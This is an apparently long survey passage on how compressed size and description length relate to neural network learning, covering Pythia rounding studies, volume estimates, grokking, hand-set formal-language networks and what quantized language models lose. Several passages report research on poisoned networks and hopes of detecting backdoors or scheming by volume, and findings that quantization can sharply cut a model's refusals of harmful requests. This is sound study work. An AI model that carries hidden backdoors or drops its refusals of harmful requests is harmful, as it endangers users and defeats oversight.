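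In 2025 a group of researchers compared such estimates with how well real language models withstand rounding. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded each model's weights to evenly spaced values between −m and m, choosing m to keep the loss as low as possible, and recorded the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, this tolerance is 0.72 bits per token, well over twice the increase for Llama 2 7B at 2 bits per weight. The researchers chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend sharply there, and they saw similar patterns at other tolerances.

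Within each model, the required number of intervals rose roughly linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is a perfect fit), though these fits leave out some checkpoints. The fits were worse when the researchers set m to the largest weight instead of tuning it.

The lines relate the coefficient to the number of grid intervals, but the formula predicts the logarithm of that number, the bits per weight, so the number itself should grow exponentially with λ. An exponential curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so the fits don't contradict the theory, but they don't test its formula.

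A more serious difficulty is that the estimates are only in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of weights. With a coefficient of 500, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula allows 500 bits for the entire model, or less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The researchers themselves describe values of this order as unrealistic. The volume law also holds only for small tolerances, where its constant c no longer matters, and 0.5 is not small.

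Training time could also explain the straight lines. In most of these models, the estimated coefficient rises smoothly with the number of training steps, and plots of the required number of intervals against training steps look much like the plots against the coefficient. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would have given similar plots. A stronger test would compare networks trained for equally long that differ in complexity.

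Other ways of damaging the weights gave mixed results:

- Low-rank factorization mostly agreed with rounding. Models with higher estimates needed to keep more of their weights, except that the requirement levelled off late in the training of the 6.9-billion-weight model.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight also agreed. Models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less of it. When the noise had the same size for all weights the pattern was less clear, possibly because the weights themselves change in size during training.
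- Pruning was inconclusive. The researchers removed randomly chosen attention heads and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps, and the loss curves were too uneven to read off a threshold.

### What the random walk measures

The estimates depend on how strongly the walk favours low loss, which β sets, and how hard it pulls the weights back. In theory β should be 1/log n, but the group that studied the Pythia models found this too small for stable estimates and used other values. They kept the settings fixed for each model and compared only its own checkpoints, assuming that any distortion would be the same across them.

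Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the walk on the one-billion-weight Pythia model, estimating coefficients for its 144 parts (attention heads and the layers between them) on a task of closing nested brackets. Under standard settings, the walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it had left the valley around the trained network. A pull strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the estimates.

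Ji and colleagues then replaced the loss with its best quadratic approximation, which let them calculate the estimate exactly at any setting. The estimate is then about half the number of directions in which the loss curves more steeply than a threshold determined by the walk's settings. They found no clear gap between steep and flat directions, which would have kept the estimate constant for thresholds within it. The estimate rose about fourfold when the threshold fell by a factor of ten, and faster still at lower thresholds. For these parts of the model, the procedure therefore gives a different number at each setting, with no basis for choosing one as the coefficient.

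The correlation with rounding is still informative. Rounding also moves every weight by a noticeable amount, which may be why a walk that strays far from the trained weights predicts the effect of rounding well. On this reading, the Pythia fits show that the same checkpoints are fragile under both ways of disturbing the weights. They are much weaker evidence that either method measures the exponent in the volume law or the length of the shortest description.

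### Estimating the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume at a fixed tolerance instead of the exponent. They estimate the probability that random initialization would produce a network that behaves like the trained one, meaning that the average KL divergence between the two networks' predictions is below 0.01 nats (0.014 bits). The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is the length in bits of Alice's message when she and Bob draw candidates from the initialization distribution.

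To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction, move the weights along it until the divergence reaches the limit, and record the distance r. With N weights, the ordinary volume of the region reachable this way is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. They adapt this calculation to count more heavily the settings that are likely at initialization.

The power N makes the average very hard to estimate. In 31 million dimensions, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 10^134,000 times as much, so a few rare long directions account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost certainly misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use statistics that the training algorithm already collects to sample flat directions more often, then correct for the bias, which raised their estimates considerably. This method is very unlikely to overestimate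 the volume by much, so the largest estimate is the most accurate. The corresponding code length is almost certainly too high, as a compressed size is.

For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was 1 in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is useless because an uncompressed file takes only 32 bits per weight. Either the estimate still misses most of the volume, or the distribution of starting weights is a bad code for trained weights, which have moved far from where they began.

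The volume also shrank surprisingly fast as the tolerance was tightened. Each halving of the tolerance added about half a bit per weight to the estimated information, or some 15 million bits in total, as if the data constrained every weight. The random-walk estimates for Pythia models, which are also meant to measure the information in a network, imply an increase of only hundreds of bits, smaller by a factor of many thousands. Scherlis and Belrose suggest two possible reasons. They measure changes in predictions, which is a stricter test than an increase in loss, and the distribution of starting weights limits how much a perfectly flat direction can contribute.

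Comparisons between networks of the same layout are more useful than the absolute numbers. As the Pythia model trained, its volume fell steeply at first and then steadily, so its estimated information content rose. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted this rise, since a network that has learned more should need a longer description. Bakhtiarifard and Wilson's estimates of complexity, by contrast, fall as networks learn.

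Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. One was trained normally on CIFAR-10. The other, the "poisoned" network, was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images, so it fitted its training data but performed worse on new images. By the end of training the poisoned network had the smaller volume, and therefore the longer description. The difference appeared even when they calculated the volume only from ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Results like this lead them to hope that volume estimates could one day reveal backdoors or scheming. But here they had a normally trained network for comparison, and for much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on the two kinds of images also diverged.

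Fan and colleagues confirmed the effect of poisoning on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adding wrongly labelled examples equal to only 3% of the original data noticeably shrank the volume. They then trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data and measured every network's volume using only the loss on a small subset. The networks trained on more data had smaller volumes but performed far better on new images.

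A small volume therefore doesn't mean that a network is bad. This fits the description-length view, because a network that has learned from 60,000 images contains information that isn't needed to fit 600 of them. If Alice had only the 600 labels to send, the network with the larger volume would give her the shorter message, although it would be worse at recognising digits. But when Fan and colleagues trained networks to separate the arms of a spiral or to do arithmetic with remainders, the solutions found on small datasets sometimes had smaller volumes than those found on larger datasets. They suggest that training may still favour volume in such cases if many small regions with similar performance together take up more space than one large region.

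## Small experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows the length of the shortest description of a released language model, so when one model compresses to a smaller size than another, we can't check that it is really simpler. Small artificial tasks make this check possible. If a short program generated the data, a short solution must exist, and for some tasks researchers have written the weights of a perfect network by hand. They can then test whether the simpler network has the smaller compressed size, and whether training finds that network.

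### Memorized sums and the rule for addition

DeMoss and colleagues studied the addition task from the first section, along with subtraction, multiplication and division, all modulo 113. They trained transformers with one or two layers on 20 to 30% of the possible pairs. Networks like these soon answer every training pair correctly but still fail on the other pairs, which suggests that they have memorized the answers. If training includes regularization, which favors simpler weights, then much later they start to answer the unseen pairs correctly too. This delayed jump, called grokking, lets researchers compare a network that holds something like a lookup table with the same network after it has learned something like the rule.

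Since bzip2 alone hardly registers the change, DeMoss and colleagues remove the noise from the weights first:

1. Approximate each weight matrix by a low-rank one that keeps only its strongest components. A threshold τ sets how many to keep.
2. Round every remaining number to a grid with step Δ.
3. Measure the loss on the training pairs, and reject the result if the loss has changed by more than the tolerance ε.
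4. Compress an accepted result with bzip2.

A search program tries many combinations of τ and Δ and keeps the smallest file. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those bzip2 produced from the raw weights.

Measured this way, the regularized networks grew while they memorized the training pairs and shrank as they began to get the unseen pairs right. The networks trained without regularization also grew while they memorized, but most stayed large and none generalized. The procedure uses only the training pairs, so test accuracy can't have influenced the sizes.

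The main results use a tolerance of 1 in natural logarithms. This is generous, since a network certain of every answer could drop to a typical probability of 37% for the right one. But the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances. For the finished networks, DeMoss and colleagues fitted a straight line to the size as a function of log ε, which is the form the volume law in the previous section predicts.

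The method ranks the two solutions correctly, but the sizes are far too large. The addition network has about six million bits of raw weights, so a file 30 to 40 times smaller still takes roughly 150,000 to 200,000 bits. A table of the training answers takes 17,400 bits, and the rule takes 72. All the generalization bounds that DeMoss and colleagues calculated from their sizes are vacuous. For a 72-bit file and the 2,554 training pairs for addition, the formula from the third section would limit the error to about 2%.

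The fall also depends on the codec. Without the low-rank step, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Someone with only those file sizes would have concluded that these networks never became simpler.

DeMoss and colleagues also designed a regularizer, which produced the smallest files. It adds random noise to the weights during training, so the network can't store anything in their last digits, and it penalizes matrices with many components of similar strength. Rounding and low-rank approximation remove these two kinds of redundancy, so the small files may partly reflect how well the regularizer suits the codec.

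### Random and rule-generated sequences

Controlling the data is another way to know the right ranking in advance. In their paper on tokens as data points, Lotfi and colleagues generated 984 sequences of 30 integers each from short arithmetic formulas, then drew random sequences from the integers that occurred in them. They trained one GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on each kind of sequence for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and rounded both models' weights to fewer and fewer levels. The model trained on random sequences lost its accuracy far sooner than the one trained on rule-generated sequences.

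The ranking is again correct, and here the two networks have the same layout and nearly the same training. But the file size at which a network fails does not measure how much it has stored. The random sequences contain 29,520 integers, or about 600,000 bits even at 20 bits per integer, while 124 million weights with only two levels each can hold up to 124 million bits. The network lost the random sequences long before the file became too small to hold them, presumably because rounding disturbed the way it had stored them.

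Lotfi and colleagues measured accuracy only on the training sequences. Their result shows that rounding the weights reduces accuracy less on rule-generated sequences, but not that the network had learned the formulas.

### Networks written by hand

Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, allow a stricter test. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab and aaabbb. A network reads the string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. To predict where the string ends, it has to count.

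Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, set the weights of an LSTM by hand. An LSTM is a type of network with a memory that it updates after each symbol. In their network, one memory cell goes up by one for every *a* and down by one for every *b*, so the network is right for strings of any length. They then trained networks of the same layout in 3,360 ways, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the regularization and the stopping rule.

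The longest training string had n = 21. The best trained network handled every string up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few, because its count had drifted. On strings up to n = 1,500 it got 77% of the predictable symbols right. The trained and hand-written networks both have a training loss of 0.358, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart.

To compare the description lengths of the hand-written LSTM and the trained network, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. The weights 2/5 and 1/10 each take 13 bits, while 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes 57. The usual regularizers penalize 1/10 more than 0.02234, because they add up the sizes of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2). The hand-written LSTM contains many weights of 127, the largest number that fits in seven bits. With the mildest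 L2 penalty that they tried, it scores about 37,000 and the trained network about 42, where lower is better. In bits, the hand-written network takes about 3,900 and the trained one about 5,900. Only the bit count correctly ranks the hand-written network first.

Lan and colleagues also argue that the hand-written network is an optimum of the description-length objective, because it had the shortest total on a two-dimensional slice through nearby weight settings. This is weak evidence, because a small step in a random direction turns every round weight into a long fraction that takes more bits to encode, so almost any network with round weights would pass the test.

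Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran the search on six languages. They used a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random and keeps the ones with better scores, because the bit count of a fraction changes too abruptly for gradient descent. The starting population included a perfect network, and the algorithm could change weights and add or remove units. The table shows the networks it selected under two objectives. The last two columns give the loss on test strings relative to the best possible loss.

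| Language | Bits in the starting network | Bits after search by description length | Bits after search with L2 | Excess loss, description length | Excess loss, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 600 | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 602 | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 1,140 | 0.1% | 10.7% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2,248 | 2.0% | 21.3% |
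| Nested sums of ones | 967 | 431 | 1,200 | −0.4% | 1.4% |
| A fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 1,330 | 2.0% | 21.0% |

With L2 regularization, the search moved from the perfect network to larger ones, which fitted the 500 training strings better than the true source of the data does but fitted new strings worse. The results were similar with L1 and with no regularization. With the description-length objective, the search kept the three smallest networks and shortened the others.

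However, two of the shortened networks are no longer correct. The one for parentheses and brackets needs 252 fewer bits for its weights but about 9 more for the training strings, so its total is shorter even though its predictions are slightly wrong. At that rate, the exact network would have the shorter total only with many thousands of training strings. The shortened network for the English fragment assigns zero probability to some grammatical continuations. So even a perfect search for the shortest description can miss the true rule when there is little data. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, the network for parentheses and brackets shrank to 490 bits and stayed exact.

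Abudy and colleagues also trained three perfect networks with ordinary gradient descent, starting from the hand-set weights. Without any regularization, the loss on test strings changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, but the bits needed for the weights rose from 274 to 5,524 for aⁿbⁿ, from 599 to 20,043 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and from 148 to 4,876 for parentheses. Tiny updates had turned the round weights into long fractions, which took 20 to 33 times as many bits to store exactly. A codec that tolerates a small change in loss would probably round away most of the extra digits, but they didn't try one.

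Searches that minimise description length can sometimes find a short network without starting from a perfect one. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) found networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, addition and several other tasks that were small enough to analyse by hand, and they proved that many are correct for every possible input. The same approach failed on matched parentheses and brackets, and Abudy and colleagues attribute this failure to the limits of the search.

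### Description-length objectives for transformers

Genetic search is far too slow for large networks, so an objective that counts bits and works with gradient descent would help. Shaw and colleagues looked for one that also comes close to Kolmogorov complexity. They start with a compiler that turns the rules of a universal computing machine into the weights of a transformer. The program goes into a row of learned vectors, which the transformer reads before its input. The compiled weights are the same for every program, so Alice and Bob can agree on them once. Describing each network then takes as many bits as its program, plus a constant.

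The number of layers limits how long the program can run, and the number of vectors limits its memory. As both grow, the code approaches the universal two-part codes from the first section, up to a constant. Shaw and colleagues call such a family of codes asymptotically optimal.

This code cannot encode the networks that training would normally produce, so they also built a more flexible version. It gives every weight a bell curve or a mixture of several, as in bits-back coding. The number of bits a weight takes depends on how much its distribution differs from a mixture of bell curves shared by a whole group of weights. If many weights cluster around a few values, the shared mixture concentrates on those values and each weight takes few bits. The code length changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. This version is also asymptotically optimal if all layers use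 the same weights.

Training with this objective produced the parity results in the first section, 870 bits when it started from compiled weights and 2.8 million when it started from random ones. From random weights, it did little better than ordinary training, which got 56% of the longer strings right. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the objective favours the right solution but the optimizer doesn't find it.

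To see why, they trained a much smaller network to copy its input, and it failed in the same way. The shared mixture had collapsed into one broad hump, while the hand-set solution has several narrow peaks. Under a broad hump, every weight value takes many bits to encode, so training does little to make the weights cluster.

In their analysis, rounding, a well-chosen number of program vectors and identical weights in every layer together give a code only a logarithmic term longer than the program. If each layer has its own weights, the code's length grows with the number of layers, however short the program is. If the program is stored in the transformer's feedforward layers instead of in vectors before the input, the number of weights grows with the square of the program's length. These weight matrices are very regular but not low-rank, so low-rank approximation can't shrink them much. A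 codec like the one in the grokking study could therefore give a large compressed size for a network that runs a short program.

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) study the network with the shortest description among all those that perfectly fit data labelled by a short program. They prove that for n numbers drawn at random between 1 and N, each labelled as prime or not, this network's error rate on new numbers is at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error rate of about 1/ln N. Beating that takes many more than (ln N)² examples, where (ln N)² is about 190 for numbers up to a million. If someone corrupts a small share of the labels, the error stays roughly in proportion to that share. The theorem does not show whether any training method finds the shortest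 network.

The failures of L1 and L2 on formal languages are consistent with the link that Musat proved between weight norm and complexity. The theorem fixes the precision of the weights, so a small weight can't hold information in its later digits, whereas in the experiments it can.

### Does complexity rise or fall during training?

In the grokking study, compressed size rises first and falls only when the network generalizes. The Pythia and local-volume studies in the previous section also found that complexity mostly rises as a language model trains. In May 2026, Bakhtiarifard and Wilson reported that complexity falls.

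Their method rounds each weight to a few bits, typically eight, and separates the bits into planes. The first plane contains the most significant bit of every weight, the second contains the next bit, and so on. They cut each plane into blocks of 4 × 4 bits and look up the complexity of each block in a table. Other researchers made such tables by running huge numbers of tiny programs and recording how often they produced each pattern, on the principle that common outputs have short programs. A plane's score is the sum of the complexities of its distinct blocks, plus the logarithm of the number of times each one occurs. They divide the network's total by the total for random weights, so a network whose weights look random scores 1.

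They found that this ratio fell during training for image classifiers and for a Pythia model with a billion weights, where it kept falling after the loss had levelled off. It rose when a small classifier began to overfit. In a grokking experiment with modulus 97, it stayed high while the network failed on unseen examples and fell when the network began to generalize. The ratio was also lower for classifiers trained on more pictures. In 100 released image models with up to 100 million weights, only the higher planes differed from random ones.

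These results are compatible with the rising curves because the methods measure different things. Before training, the addition network's weights are random, so the bit-pattern ratio starts near its maximum of 1 and has little room to rise. DeMoss and colleagues measure how many bits are needed to keep the loss within the tolerance. An untrained network does no better than guessing, and neither does one whose weights are all zero, so almost any description of the weights meets the tolerance. Their measure therefore starts low and has little room to fall. The bit-pattern ratio mostly reflects how much of the starting randomness training has replaced with order. Compressed size with a loss tolerance, like the volume and random-walk estimates, reflects how much the predictions depend on the weights.

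The two kinds of measure agree where the starting noise matters less. Both are high while a network has only memorized its training data and fall when it generalizes.

The bit-pattern score is also not a description length. It depends on how often each block occurs but not on where, so Bob couldn't rebuild the weights from it. If a plane consists of a million blocks, each chosen at random from the same two patterns, the score is well under 200 bits, but describing the order of the blocks takes a million bits. There are only 65,536 different blocks, and in a large network nearly all of them can occur. Once they do, as Bakhtiarifard and Wilson explain, the score grows only through the counts and no longer reflects further structure. They also note that adding up the planes' scores ignores any patterns the planes share.

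The method may be more useful for deciding how far to round the weights. In five image classifiers, most of the structure was in the top five bit planes, and accuracy fell little until the weights had four to six bits.

### From small networks to large ones

In toy experiments, compressed size works fairly well for telling a network that memorizes from one that computes the same thing by a rule, provided the two have the same layout and the same amount of training. A codec with a loss tolerance tends to compress the network that uses the rule to a clearly smaller size. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the networks are alike, because leaving out one step of the compression was enough to hide the fall in size in some of the grokking runs.

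In a language model, this kind of change would be too small to notice in the total size. If a model with seven billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, replaced a memorized table of 2,554 sums with the rule for addition, it would save at most 17,400 bits out of 28 billion. That is less than a millionth of the file and much less than the effect of a slightly different tolerance. Detecting the change would require measuring the sums separately from everything else the model has learned. Text also has no single short rule behind it. A language model that knows more facts should need more bits, so a larger compressed size doesn't necessarily mean that it learned in a worse way.

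The experiments also give little reason to assume that a large model has found the shortest solution. Gradient descent from random weights did not find the short network for aⁿbⁿ or for parity. Even when training began at a perfect network, the standard objectives moved the weights away from it. Grokking shows that weight decay can push a network from memorizing towards a rule, but the networks in those experiments kept training long after they had fitted the data perfectly. Their task also had no noise and a single correct answer for every input. Large language models rarely train under such conditions.

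## What released language models keep and lose when compressed

Most of the compressed sizes discussed so far were tested only for whether the average loss on some text stays within a tolerance. An average can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a compressed model answers 10,000 questions, and gets 500 wrong that the original got right and 500 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy is unchanged, but one answer in ten is different, and the 500 new errors may all concern the same subject.

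### Image classifiers and distilled students

Researchers first noticed this uneven loss in image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each level of pruning to separate its effect from random variation between training runs. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 categories shifted by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such categories to 637. The categories that lost accuracy lost far more, on average, than the others gained.

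They then looked for images on which the most common answer of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning they found 5,136 among the 50,000 test images. These images were hard even for the unpruned networks, which got only about 40% of them right. People labelled a sample without knowing which group each image belonged to. They judged that 59% of the affected images showed several objects, against 40% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, against 9%. Part of the effect is noise. Rounding the weights to 16 bits changed average accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, yet the most common answer differed on 2,019 images, probably because the networks had been nearly evenly split on them.

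Distillation gives even less control over individual answers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave student and teacher the same layout, so the student could have copied the teacher exactly. On handwritten digits, with nearly 700,000 images to learn from, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. On small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed far lower, even after they added artificially generated photographs. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which can only happen if the student fails to copy the teacher. Stanton and colleagues blame much of the failure on optimization, since the student disagreed with the teacher even on images it had trained on.

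*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, and *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, among distilled language models, agreement with the teacher correlated only weakly with performance. A good test score therefore does not show that the student computes the teacher's function.

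### Rare words and obscure facts

For language models, the clearest recent evidence concerns vocabulary. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights in GGUF, a common file format for running models on personal machines. Each model was asked to write sentences using each of 429 rare English words and, separately, to define each word.

At about 2.6 bits per weight, the eight models with fewer than two billion weights gave 20 to 67% fewer correct definitions than the originals. One of the eight had no build that small, so its figure is for 3 bits. After rounding, Granite-4.0-H-1B, with one billion weights, still used the requested word in 89% of its sentences, down from 91%, but it defined only 48% of the words correctly, down from 84%. The original defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The rounded version described it as a possible misspelling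 of "dire" and also wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The losses were smaller for common words. The smallest model, rounded to 3 bits, lost 47% of its correct definitions of rare words and 3% of those of common words.

How much a model lost depended strongly on its size. Most models with three billion weights or more lost at most 14% of their definitions at 2.6 bits, and in the usual 4-bit format no model with at least one billion weights had a significant loss. Three builds produced gibberish at 2.6 bits. Singh and colleagues measured perplexity for one of them, and it rose from 9 to 21,797. Perplexity was a poor guide to less severe damage. Granite-4.0-H-1B's perplexity rose by 48% and it lost 44% of its definitions, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 45% and it lost less than 4%.

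The evidence is mixed on whether obscure facts disappear first, as rare words did. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested factual recall in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Recall at 8 bits was close to the original for two of the three compression methods they tried, and losses at 4 bits were modest. Losses were larger in the smaller model of a family and for kinds of facts that the original already recalled imperfectly.

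But Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite when they sorted questions by how popular their subjects were. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. The original models were about 30 points more accurate on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and the compressed models were still more accurate on popular subjects unless compression ruined them altogether. However, compression removed a larger share of the models' knowledge of popular subjects than of obscure ones. The difference was a few points for 4-bit rounding and much larger for pruning in fixed patterns, such as keeping two of every four weights. This ordering was less consistent on a second set of questions.

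Singh and colleagues see no conflict, because a subject's popularity differs from a word's frequency and their models of this size also lost few rare words. Another possible reason is that the obscure questions a model gets right often have guessable answers, which it can still guess after damage that would make it forget a memorized answer.

Changes in individual answers are more informative about compressed size than average accuracy. Under mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ or removing 30% of the weights, average accuracy hardly moved. But the models gave wrong answers to 22 to 35% of the questions they had answered correctly before, so they must have gained nearly as many correct answers elsewhere. Bias also shifted with little change in the average. A 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B chose stereotyped answers about 6 points more often for men and 4 points less often for women, while its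 overall score barely changed.

### Other languages

The evidence on languages other than English is thinner. Singh and colleagues cite two earlier results. Marie and Fujita (2025) found that aggressive rounding disproportionately harmed translation involving languages with little training text. Marchisio and colleagues (2024) found that scores on automatic benchmarks in Japanese fell by 1.7% on average, while human ratings of answers to realistic prompts fell by 16%. Japanese has plenty of text, so the second result mainly suggests that automatic benchmarks can understate the damage.

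*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) gives contrary evidence. The quantizers it studies use a sample of text, usually English, to determine which weights to round most carefully. For Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, an English sample did not disproportionately hurt scores on translated questions, and samples in other languages gave no significant improvement. That study also relied on automatic scoring, and it acknowledges that human raters might have found a difference. A model of that size may have more spare capacity.

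### Long reasoning

A model that works through a problem in thousands of steps can go wrong at any of them, so small rounding errors might add up. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) gives this as a reason to test reasoning models separately. It finds that models that learned to reason by distillation tolerate rounding better than those that learned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

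*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports accuracy for one reasoning model on tests of different difficulty, before and after rounding with GPTQ:

| Bits per weight | School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Change in length of AIME answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91.1% | 45.6% | – |
| 4 | 91.1% | 45.6% | 13% longer |
| 3 | 90.1% | 30.0% | 34% longer |

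At 3 bits the model lost a third of its correct answers in competition mathematics (AIME) and almost none in school arithmetic. Scores on such tests are noisy, and the 4-bit version beat the original by 8 points on a set of science questions, but the drop on AIME was twice as large. Smaller models lose accuracy with less compression. In a 2025 study that Singh and colleagues cite, a model with 14 billion weights stayed at 89% on school arithmetic when it went from about 5 bits to 3, while one with 1.5 billion fell from 59% to 47%.

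### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes and other harm. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked whether a rounded model that still writes well also still refuses. The study covers 51 combinations of six models and several formats. In nine of them, the quality of the text stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by at least ten points. The table lists six of the nine:

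| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4 bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2.6 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The number of bits does not explain these losses. With a language model as the judge, the refusal rate of all six models stayed within 3 points of the original in the usual 4-bit GGUF format, but changed by up to 51 points under GPTQ and 57 under AWQ, another 4-bit method. Kadadekar looked for a cause inside the models without much success. The internal direction associated with refusal was almost unchanged in every rounded version. Text quality here means similarity to reference texts and coherence. The largest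 models had only about seven billion weights, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

Rounding does not always weaken refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes earlier findings that it can also make a model refuse more.

### Why longer training makes a model harder to round

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how the damage depends on training. They trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded them with GPTQ and recorded the rise in loss. For a model with N weights, trained on D tokens and rounded to P bits per weight, they fitted

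δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/γ)

where C, a, b and γ are positive constants. The fit is good (R² = 0.97), and since a and b are close, the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of training tokens per weight.

Because of the last factor, each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same amount. The extra losses for Llama 2 7B in the second section roughly follow this pattern, growing about fourfold with each bit removed below 4. This happens because removing a bit doubles the step of the grid, which doubles the rounding errors, and the loss rises quadratically with those errors.

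If we set δ equal to a tolerance ε and solve for P, with a = b, we get the number of bits per weight that a model needs:

P = γ · [ln(C/ε) + a · ln(D/N)]

Every doubling of the training text therefore adds the same number of bits to each weight, though the file before rounding stays the same size. This agrees with the Pythia models, which needed finer grids as training went on. If the models in a family train on similar amounts of text, the smaller ones get more tokens per weight, which would also fit the finding that small models lose more when compressed. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed training budget.

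At some point, further training makes the rounded model worse, because the damage from rounding grows faster than the unrounded model's loss falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest as an intuition that training on more data packs more information into the weights, so the same change to the weights destroys more of it.

Their formula for rounding during training instead treats low precision as a reduction in the number of weights, from N to N(1 − e^(−P/γ′)), where γ′ is another fitted constant. *1-Bit Wonder* uses a similar rule. Both formulas predict average loss, so they do not identify which behaviours a rounded model loses.

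### How many bits a weight can memorize

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model's weights can store. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, it has memorized the other 604. The total memorized over all sequences rose with the size of the dataset until it reached a plateau, which they take as the model's capacity.

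The plateau was at about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with a million weights could hold around 5,000 of these sequences. Training at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on another family of transformers but found only 0.78 bits per weight. Better training might store more information, so the measured capacity is a lower bound on what the weights could hold.

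For these models, memorization gives a lower limit on compressed size, which no codec can provide. Suppose someone compressed a full model to 2 bits per weight and it still encoded the random sequences as briefly as before. The compressed model and the encoded sequences together would then be shorter than the original sequences, which is impossible for nearly all random data. The compressed model must therefore take up at least about 3.6 bits per weight. The argument fails for ordinary text because nobody knows the length of its shortest description.

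For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues measured how much of a passage a model had memorized by how many fewer bits it needed to encode the passage than a stronger reference model did. As the amount of training text grew, memorization rose until the model ran out of room and then fell. At that point the model began to predict new text better.

### Does the size mainly count stored facts?

A small model needs about four bits to encode a token of ordinary text, so text should fill 3.6 bits per weight at roughly one token per weight. Kumar and colleagues trained well past that point, on about 7 to 870 tokens per weight, and the damage from rounding was still growing. Rounding such models therefore probably destroys mostly information that helps with many passages, including facts as well as grammar and skills, rather than memorized passages.

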